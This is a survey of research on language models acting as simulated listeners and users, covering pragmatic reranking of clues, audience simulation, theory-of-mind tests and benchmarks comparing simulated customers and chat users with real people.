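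To choose a clue for target s, the speaker draws from 32 candidates with these probabilities:

S_prag(u | s) = S_base(u | s)·L(s | u) / Σ S_base(u′ | s)·L(s | u′)

This is the product of the base speaker and listener model from the opening section, divided by the sum of that product over the candidates u′. The base speaker is a language model that gives a clue either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows the average distance between the guesses and the target for clues written by the open model Qwen3 32B and by people.

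| Source of the clue | Qwen3 32B guessing | Llama3 70B guessing | People guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Direct prompt, reweighted | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, reweighted | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| People | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

When people did the guessing, reweighting reduced the error by 3.6 points for direct prompting and 2.6 points for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning without reweighting reduced it by only 1.3 points. A language model can therefore improve its own clues by acting as the listener, without training on the game.

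Using models as judges exaggerated the improvement from reweighting. The gains were almost twice as large with Qwen3 guessing as with people, and about one and a half times as large with Llama3, which had no part in choosing the clues. Some of the difference may be noise, because the researchers averaged only five human guesses for each machine-written clue, and chance variation in such an average adds more error to good clues than to bad ones. But the ranking of the clues also differed. Qwen3 guessed better from its own reweighted clues than from human-written ones, whereas people did the opposite. Each human-written clue was the best of six according to the guesses of 15 people, so human listeners had in effect already reranked these clues, which made them a demanding standard.

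A second language model is also not a fully independent judge. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the judgements of 18 models with those of readers. The typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as strongly as readers agreed with one another, and no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. If Llama3 and Qwen3 share a misunderstanding that people don't have, using Llama3 as the held-out listener will not reveal it.

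Reweighting brought people's guesses closer to the target in some cases and moved them further away in others. When the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, the direct prompt produced "jeans", which people placed at 84 on average, and reweighting replaced it with "novella", which they placed at 49. When the target was 65 on a scale from art to commerce, both unweighted speakers produced "advertising", which people placed at 64.6 on average. With step-by-step reasoning and reweighting, the clue became "branding", and the average guess rose to 74.5.

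### Simulating an audience

Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, used role-play to choose messages for everyday and professional situations. GPT-4 did all the work, in four steps:

1. Given a situation and a goal, it wrote three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox piece.
2. It wrote three messages for each piece of advice and for each pair of pieces, making 30 candidates.
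3. It listed the audiences that could affect the goal, described their points of view and gave each a weight.
4. Playing each audience in turn, it compared every message with every other. The message with the most weighted wins was the output.

Liu and colleagues compared messages in pairs because language models often give similar messages the same rating when rating them one at a time. This method requires many judgments, since thirty messages form 435 pairs and GPT-4 judged each pair three times for each audience.

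The test of the choices used ratings from 652 people in the UK, who rated from 0 to 10 how much each message would help or harm the speaker's goal. Each message got 20 ratings. The agreement column below gives the share of message pairs that GPT-4 put in the same order as the average human ratings. Ties count as half, and guessing would score 50%.

| Situation | Agreement | Average of the 30 messages | Chosen message |
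|---|---|---|---|
| Airline statement after a crash | 63% | 6.03 | 7.95 |
| Product launch | 67% | 6.03 | 7.05 |
| Bargaining over a vase | 53% | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| Barista and customer | 64% | 4.08 | 5.40 |
| Sharing secrets | 78% | 5.36 | 5.55 |
| Dating profile | 41% | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| White lie on a date | 43% | 6.75 | 6.70 |
| Marriage argument | 65% | 6.18 | 7.80 |

The chosen messages averaged 6.4. Messages that GPT-4 wrote without this procedure averaged 5.5, or 5.9 when it reasoned step by step first. The 30 candidates averaged 5.7, which is below the step-by-step score, so the chosen messages' whole lead over step-by-step reasoning comes from ranking.

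The size of the gain also fits the theory of reranking. Applied to the agreement rates and the spread of human ratings in each situation, the correlation formula predicts an average gain of about 0.5 points from 30 candidates, and the actual gain was 0.7. Results for single situations are much less reliable because each depends on one chosen message. For example, agreement was highest for sharing secrets, but the chosen message there was only 0.2 points above average.

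In both dating situations, GPT-4 ranked the messages less accurately than chance. In the bargaining situation, it chose a message based on the unorthodox advice, which was to offer the artisan publicity on social media in exchange for a discount. People gave messages based on this advice an average of 5.56, compared with 6.20 for the others. When Liu and colleagues removed the advice, agreement rose to 69% and the chosen message scored 6.60. They could tell that the advice was the problem only because people had already rated the messages, and someone preparing to bargain would not have those ratings. This is a small example of how a wider search finds candidates that the listener model overrates.

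Giving the simulated audience detailed identities does not necessarily improve the ranking. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used records from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines on its visitors and counted clicks. Two language models rated the headlines, both as a generic reader and as ten invented people with different demographic profiles. Each headline received 30 ratings with each method.

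GPT-4.1 picked the most-clicked headline in 62% of 188 tests as a generic reader, compared with 42% for the panel of ten. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were 55% and 39%. Maiorano selected tests with clear winners, so the success rates would probably be lower on ordinary ones. In a supplementary comparison using Reddit posts, the panel did better at picking the top title, so the result may not hold for other audiences. These tests cover the ranking of messages and don't measure whether role-played users behave like real people in a conversation.

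Role-play can also test what a reader learns, which comes closer to measuring understanding than asking for a preference does. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) describes simulated readers that answer questions from background knowledge, read a science news article, form a short memory of it and answer again without the text. The article's score is how much their answers improve. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match the distribution of answers in a study with people.

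### Building a listener from separate steps

A language model given a single prompt may miss a meaning that depends on what the speaker could have said instead. For example, "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct than an ordinary killing, because the speaker avoided the simpler "Black Bart killed the sheriff."

Tsvilodub and colleagues built a listener that makes this inference in explicit steps. Given a sentence and two possible events, one typical and one unusual, a language model generates other descriptions of each event and checks whether any is simpler than the speaker's sentence. If an event has a simpler description, a fixed rule eliminates it, on the assumption that the speaker would have used that description. The rule then selects the remaining event that the language model rates most likely in general.

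When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly which event the speaker meant, it almost always chose the typical one, which was right for "killed" and wrong for "caused to die". The step-by-step listener, which used the same language model, was right about 80% of the time for both kinds of sentence. It was somewhat less accurate than direct questioning on the "killed" sentences but much more accurate on the "caused to die" sentences, though the test had only 15 stories.

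In the same framework's reference game, which expands descriptions over several rounds, the system was weakest at judging whether a description was true of each object. With four wrong objects in view, it often had a description that excluded all of them after the first round, but failed to detect this and kept adding details. GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026, and a current model might need fewer explicit steps. Separating the steps still helps a researcher tell whether a failure came from the candidates or from how they were judged.

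### Better at judging than at producing

Using one language model as both speaker and listener makes sense if it can recognise a good utterance more reliably than it can produce one. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared these abilities in 14 models on three tasks:

- **False assumptions.** A question such as "How old is the current king of France?" assumes something untrue. As speaker, the model should reject the assumption. As judge, it reads an answer and decides whether the answer accepted or rejected the assumption.
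- **Word choice.** "The sun" is normal and "a sun" is odd, because people know of only one. The speaker fills a gap with one of two words, such as "the" or "a", and the judge decides whether a completed sentence is appropriate.
- **Deduction.** The speaker supplies a colour that makes a conclusion follow from some statements. The judge decides whether a given conclusion follows.

Most models were more accurate as judges than as speakers. In the word-choice task, the difference for Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points. Some of the strongest models were better as speakers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every gap correctly but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges, and GPT-4.1 was 28 points better at completing deductions than at judging them.

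Several of these gaps are hard to interpret because a judge is more likely than a speaker to be right by guessing. In the deduction task, a judge that guesses true or false is right half the time, while a speaker has to name a suitable colour. In one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption 2% of the time as speaker and was right just over 30% of the time as judge, which is about what random guessing among the judge's three labels would achieve. Some models also ignored the required format. In the deduction task, only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements were readable, which explains its very low score there. The word-choice task gives the fairest comparison, since both roles involved two options.

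Sieker and Zarrieß then checked whether a model that judged an item correctly also produced a correct answer for it. They found that the relationship between judging and answering correctly varied.

| Model and task | Correct production when the judgement was right | Correct production when the judgement was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, false assumptions in one dataset | 97% | 3% |
| LLaMA-8B, same dataset | 6% | 22% |
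| GPT-4o, word choice | 64% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, word choice | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1, deduction | 97% | 50% |
| Olmo-2-32B, deduction | 2% | 44% |

The models appear to have judged their own answers, and the strong link in the first row may simply reflect a tendency to label any answer a rejection of the false assumption. A judge that always did so would be right exactly when the model had rejected the assumption, which would give figures of 100% and 0%. GPT-4o's figures were close to these. Such a judge would be useless for reranking, because it would approve good and bad candidates alike.

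A real advantage in judging does create an opportunity. Suppose a speaker produces a good answer 30% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the speaker draws answers until the judge accepts one, the accepted answer is good with probability

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The success rate has more than doubled without any change to the speaker. But if only 2% of the speaker's answers are good, the same judge raises the success rate to just 8%. If 30% are good but the judge accepts 80% of the speaker's own bad answers as well as 80% of the good ones, the rate stays at 30%.

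We cannot tell from the study which of these cases applies, because Sieker and Zarrieß did not test reranking. Their judges assessed one response at a time instead of choosing among several candidates from the same speaker. They also assessed whether a response was appropriate or logically valid, not whether a particular listener would understand it. Better evidence comes from the number game, where Qwen3's ranking of its own clues helped people guess, and from the navigation experiments, where human-level ranking improved directions much more than human-level candidates did.

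Most pragmatics benchmarks test only judgement. A typical question about an implicature, a meaning that the speaker implies without stating, gives a short exchange and several interpretations to choose from. *On the Same Wavelength?* reports in its review of earlier work that large models score highly on such benchmarks, but that even leading models may fall short of people in communication games. A high score is therefore a reason to try a model as a listener, but is only weak evidence of how well the model would write for one.

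### The dispute over false beliefs

The best-known tests of theory of mind involve false beliefs. One person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. To predict where the first person will look for it, the test-taker must keep that person's belief separate from the facts. Listener models require the same separation, because the speaker usually knows something the listener does not.

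In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass these tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 initially scored 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old. In response to Kosinski, Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that this changed the person's belief.

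Kosinski's later version used 40 new stories written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis, so the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The new stories do not fully answer Ullman's objection, since a model could still respond to the familiar pattern of a false-belief story without working out what the person can see. A speaker relying on a model that made this error would explain the contents of a transparent bag to someone looking at them.

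Newer models do much better than the ones in that dispute. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let one's own knowledge affect predictions about someone who knows less. Each model gave the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. GPT-5's answers were almost perfect and showed no such bias. GPT-4o gave the right container a probability of only 43% when the story did not reveal where the object had gone.

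Success on these tests may not depend on a mechanism specialized for reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B. Some of its components track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. They respond both to false beliefs and to outdated photographs, which involve no one's point of view. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. For reranking, the mechanism matters less than whether the model's predictions stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. There is some reason to doubt that they do, at least with older models. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's predictions about people's actions looked less human when the same logical problem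 was presented in a story about films instead of one about containers.

### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

A language model can correctly identify what a person believes but fail to use that belief when predicting what the person will do. The SimpleToM benchmark tests this with scenes such as a shopper picking up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. Its questions include whether the shopper knows about the problem and what the shopper will do next. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, well below the 50% expected by chance on two-option questions. It seems to have predicted what people would do if they had the information given to the model.

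Reminding the models of the character's mental state raised their accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Developers could do the same with a prompted listener by asking first what the listener knows and then how they will take the utterance. Reminders only partly fix the problem, however, and Saxena and colleagues tested three fairly small open models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for such gaps: the model lacks the ability, has it but does not use it unprompted, or represents the belief without connecting it to the choice of action. The success of reminders favours the second explanation in some cases.

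Choosing words for a partner tests the ability more directly. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model, each assigned a profession, try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For a baker and a sailor, the list might be "oven", "anchor", "galley" and "time", where "galley" suits both and "time" suits neither in particular. If each knows the other's profession, "galley" is the natural choice. If only the baker knows both, the baker should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time".

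Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases. In the third, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Most of the other models, which were smaller, succeeded in only about 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. The better-informed player usually caused the failure by choosing a word that its partner had no reason to choose.

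Models may also project their own preferences onto other people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had pairs of agents negotiate over five issues, with a private table showing how much each issue was worth to each side. A language model then read the transcripts and guessed a negotiator's top priority. It received its own table, which either matched that negotiator's or conflicted with it. With the same transcripts, it guessed correctly 66.6% of the time when the tables matched and 51.6% when they conflicted. A listener model with this bias would overrate messages that suit a reader who shares its information and interests. One model made all the guesses, so other models might be less affected.

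In role-play, a simulated listener may also use information meant only for the speaker. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with game characters. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden. The language model playing the character understands the sentence, but the character should not. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a twin that hid a different fact, then subtracted the share of replies that mentioned the twin's fact from the share that mentioned the scene's own.

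Across 11 open models, this difference was 67 percentage points when the speech was in a language the character did not know and 72 when the character could not hear it. Most of the models could correctly identify what the character had understood or heard. In the language-barrier scenes where they did so, the difference was still 68 points.

Most of the proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character knew, but fell to 3 with more reasoning. Changing several features of the prompt's wording and layout at once raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points, so a model that passes one test may leak information when a developer formats the same scene differently.

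In reranking, a leak of this kind could make every candidate look clear, just as a rater who already knows the target may approve of the hat caption. Zhang found that the leaks stopped when the model received only what the character could observe. The prompt in the number game likewise leaves out the target. Limiting the input this way is easy in a game that records what each player can see and hear, but a speaker writing for a real person has no such record and must estimate what that person knows.

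## Comparisons of simulated users with real ones

A listener model for a single utterance predicts one reaction, such as which photograph a person will choose. In a conversation the reaction is another message, which the assistant answers, and the exchange goes on. A user simulator therefore has to predict the next message from everything written so far and from what the user wants. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the two sides of the conversation as

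P_user(uₜ₊₁ | I, cₜ) and P_assistant(aₜ₊₁ | cₜ, uₜ₊₁)

where I is the user's goal, cₜ is the conversation up to turn t, u is a user's message and a is an assistant's reply. Only the simulator's formula contains I, because the assistant has to work out the goal from the messages.

A developer can score an assistant by having it talk to the simulator about a set of tasks and counting the successes. To train the assistant, the developer runs several conversations from the same starting point, scores each, and makes the replies in the better conversations more likely. A simulator's error does more damage in a conversation than in a simulated response to a single message, because it changes the rest of the conversation. For example, if simulated customers always give their order number unprompted, the assistant never learns to ask for it.

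### People in the place of simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated customers differ from people. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an assistant can look up and change the records of an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks, with three human conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

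One task was to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The same differences appear across all the tasks.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
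|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, whereas people gave them when asked. When the assistant pulled up the wrong booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and suggested another way to proceed.

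Such customers are easier to serve. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

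These success rates come from an automatic check of whether the database ends up in the expected state, and the human customers often disagreed with it. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check may still be right in some of these cases, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the company's rules forbid. The check was also the same for human and simulated customers, so the higher success rates with simulated customers are still good evidence that they were easier to serve.

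Language models were also too generous when they filled in the survey that people completed after each conversation. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 gave ratings that were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the assistant seemed and by 18% for its overall performance, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for logo and banner images and the assistant delivered no image files, but the simulated user called the package "perfect".

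### What the similarity index averages

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a single index from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, with 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people.

The index is the plain average of six scores. Four describe behaviour: style of communication, how customers give information, how they seek or offer clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these is itself an average over several measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

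100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100, and its share of short messages scores 7. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. For the sixth, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the gap in each band between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people, and subtract the average gap from 100.

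| | Index | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.1 | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 74.6 | 88.3 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B score almost the same on the index, but Qwen's style is much closer to people's, while GPT-4o reacts to problems more as people do. A developer who wants to know how an assistant handles annoyed customers would therefore choose differently from one who wants realistic wording, and neither could use the index to decide.

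Equal weights also make some serious errors look small. A simulator that raised the assistant's success rate by 14 points in every band would lose 14 points on the last score but only 2.3 on the index. Inflating the success rate would probably be the worst fault for anyone using the benchmark to decide whether an assistant is ready for customers.

The behaviour scores compare averages, so they can also miss a lack of variety. Suppose some customers are polite in every message and most are never polite, for an average of 15%. A simulator whose customers were all polite in 15% of their messages would get a perfect score. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reuses 483 of the human conversations and reports several measures separately, including the error in the overall success rate and whether the assistant, the user or the environment caused each failure.

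Correcting one fault in a simulated user can worsen another. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini so that it would reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

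The human data also have limits. The participants were playing customers with invented problems, and people may be less patient when their own money is at stake. They all lived in the United States and dealt with a single assistant. The reactions score also counts certain words in any message, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake.

### Coding and writing

Users who ask for help with code or an essay have goals of their own, so studying them avoids the problem of role-play. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with the users in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had every simulator pursue the same goals with another assistant.

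Their method compares the variety of behaviour as well as the average. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. A program then sorts the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. The simulator produces a behaviour too rarely if real users fall into that group often and simulated ones rarely do, and too often if the reverse is true. The Jensen–Shannon divergence summarises both kinds of mismatch, and is 0 when the two sets of users are spread over the groups in the same proportions.

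| Compared with real users | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another, and the gap was usually wider for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way people reject a solution and ask for another, but not their terse, businesslike messages. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely express. Larger models were not consistently better, as the two Llama models illustrate.

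Part of the gap may come from the assistants. The real users in the first row were talking to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users were talking to Qwen3.5-122B, a much newer model. A better assistant gives users less to complain about, so even a perfect simulator might have behaved differently from the people in WildChat.

Mixing two simulators sometimes helped. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each simulated a random share of the users, the divergence for coding fell to 0.226, lower than with either model alone. Mixing simulators that behave alike, as many do, did not help.

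HumanLM-opinion and UserLM-8b, small models trained to imitate people, are among the closest to real users in this test, although UserLM-8b had trained on conversations that overlap with it. Yet they scored only 46.9 and 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. A customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions, whereas a WildChat user has only a broad goal, and a model can imitate one well and the other badly. How closely a model resembles people therefore depends on the task and on what the researcher measures, and neither study establishes which kind of resemblance a developer needs.

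### Judging a simulator by the assistant it produces

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test, training copies of the same assistant with different simulators and asking people which copy was better. They varied only the simulator and kept the starting assistant, scoring and training method the same.

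All the simulators in the main comparison used the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B. Three were role-players, ordinary assistant models prompted to act as a user. The simplest got a goal and instructions such as not to be too detailed. A second started each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third got a randomly chosen personality, such as being impatient. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the fourth, training the model further to predict what real users in WildChat wrote next.

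The assistant had 3 billion parameters. It held conversations of up to five exchanges with its simulator, and two other language models then scored each conversation from 0 to 10. These judges were given the user's goal, but the assistant was not.

In the human test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two anonymous assistants. They chose a topic they knew something about. For at least five turns, they saw both assistants' replies side by side, picked the better one and continued from it.

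| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People showed no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the role-player, even though that training had greatly raised its scores in conversations with the role-player. They modestly but clearly preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

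People did not test the other two role-players, so the study does not show how much of the advantage would remain against a better role-player. WildBench, a test made from 1,024 real conversations, gives some indication. Each conversation comes with a checklist of what a good reply should do, and language models that had no part in the training checked which items each reply satisfied.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
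|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Simplest role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with random personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Adding personalities closed about half of the gap between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench may be somewhat biased towards the fine-tuned simulator because its conversations come from WildChat, like the simulator's training data, although Suh and colleagues kept WildBench's conversations out of that data. The human study doesn't have this problem, and its results also favour the fine-tuned simulator.

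The benefit was largest for creative writing, role-playing and editing. For mathematics and coding, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did not differ significantly from the one trained with the simplest role-player. Practice with realistic simulated users seems to have taught the assistant to follow what a person wants over several turns without making it better at solving problems.

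Suh and colleagues then tried larger simulators. For the role-player with personalities, replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B left the share of checklist items at 57.5% and 59.2%, neither a significant change from 57.7%. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the shares were 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, so most of the gain came from the step to 32 billion. A likely explanation is that a larger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model can learn more about how people write. The larger fine-tuned simulators were also better at predicting what real users wrote, which supports this explanation. Suh and colleagues measured the effect of size only on WildBench, so it is uncertain whether people would notice it.

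The experiment tests the simulator only as a conversation partner, because separate judges supplied the reward and the simulator was never used to rank replies.

The human test also measured which replies participants preferred, without checking what they had understood. Participants explained their choices by saying that a reply was longer, better organised or more personal. It is uncertain how far the result extends to much larger assistants, which already handle awkward users better and may gain less from training with them.

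### Testing an assistant on a different simulator

Few developers can recruit 283 people every time they change a simulator. As a cheaper check, Suh and colleagues propose training an assistant with one simulator and testing it with another. This is the conversational version of using a held-out listener in a reference game. For the test, they fine-tuned a second simulator on WildChat conversations from a later period and with different assistants. The table gives average scores out of 100.

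| Partner in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with random personalities | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| First fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When paired with the simplest role-player, the three trained assistants look equally good. When paired with the second fine-tuned simulator, which none of them had interacted with before, the assistant trained on real users' messages scores almost 10 points higher than the one trained with the simplest role-player. People also preferred that assistant, so testing with this simulator would have led a developer to the right choice.

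It would also have led the developer to expect too much. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even with unfamiliar partners, but people liked the two equally. The scores appear to come from the two judges that supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to score well with those judges in particular. Changing the simulator does not reveal this, and a stricter check would change the judges as well. The human test also covered only writing, so the gain may have been in other kinds of task.

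A simulator fine-tuned on real messages also makes a better test partner than a second role-player, which may share the first one's excessive politeness.

### Newer simulators and training methods

Simulated customers have not become harder to serve as language models have improved. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. The human figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with an assistant based on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took it from that study, part of the gap comes from a better assistant rather than easier customers.

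Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside the models. They had a model reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two roles. Adding this difference while the model played a user made its messages shorter and more casual, and made it more likely to give up on a conversation. However, it gave up at the same turn as the real user in at most 5.9% of cases. The change also exaggerated whatever behaviour the prompt asked for, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users.

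Training on human conversations has given better results. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Human raters could hardly tell the best model's conversations from real ones and found GPT-4o-mini's the least realistic. GPT-4o-mini, when used as a judge, rated its own simulated customers as more coherent than the real ones. A trained classifier still identified the best model's conversations 97.7% of the time, so simulated conversations that each seem real to a person can differ from real ones as a group.

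*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge model mistakes its message for the real user's. In chats, people who saw both messages picked the simulator's as the human one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only learned to predict users' messages. On Reddit discussions, the new method reached 50%. The tests covered single replies, and Wang and colleagues did not use the simulator to train an assistant.

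Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on millions of human messages, including some whose writers had also recorded what they were thinking. They then taught it 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. They trained one assistant with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both with nine other simulators. The first assistant scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The nine include both general-purpose models and models trained to imitate users, so the test covers a broader range of simulators than Suh and colleagues' test, but no people tried the assistants.

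Naous and colleagues address whether a simulator can also do the ranking, a question left open by work that used separate judges. Before writing each message, their simulator privately rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5. It learned this from WildChat conversations to which Gemini 3.1 Pro had added ratings. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the simulators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with people's, depending on model size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. However, this test compared whole conversations about different things, while reranking requires a correlation among replies to the same message.

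They then trained an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, using either the simulator's own ratings or a separate judge's as the reward.

| User simulator | Source of the reward | WildBench items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-player | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-player | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without ratings | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% |
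| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The simulator's own ratings worked as well as the separate judge's and took less than half the computation. The choice of simulator mattered much less than in Suh and colleagues' experiment, with less than 2 points between the best and worst. The grading was not fully independent, because Gemini 3.1 Pro both produced the ratings the simulator learned from and graded the assistants against the checklist. No one can tell whether the simulator ranked replies as people would until people use these assistants.

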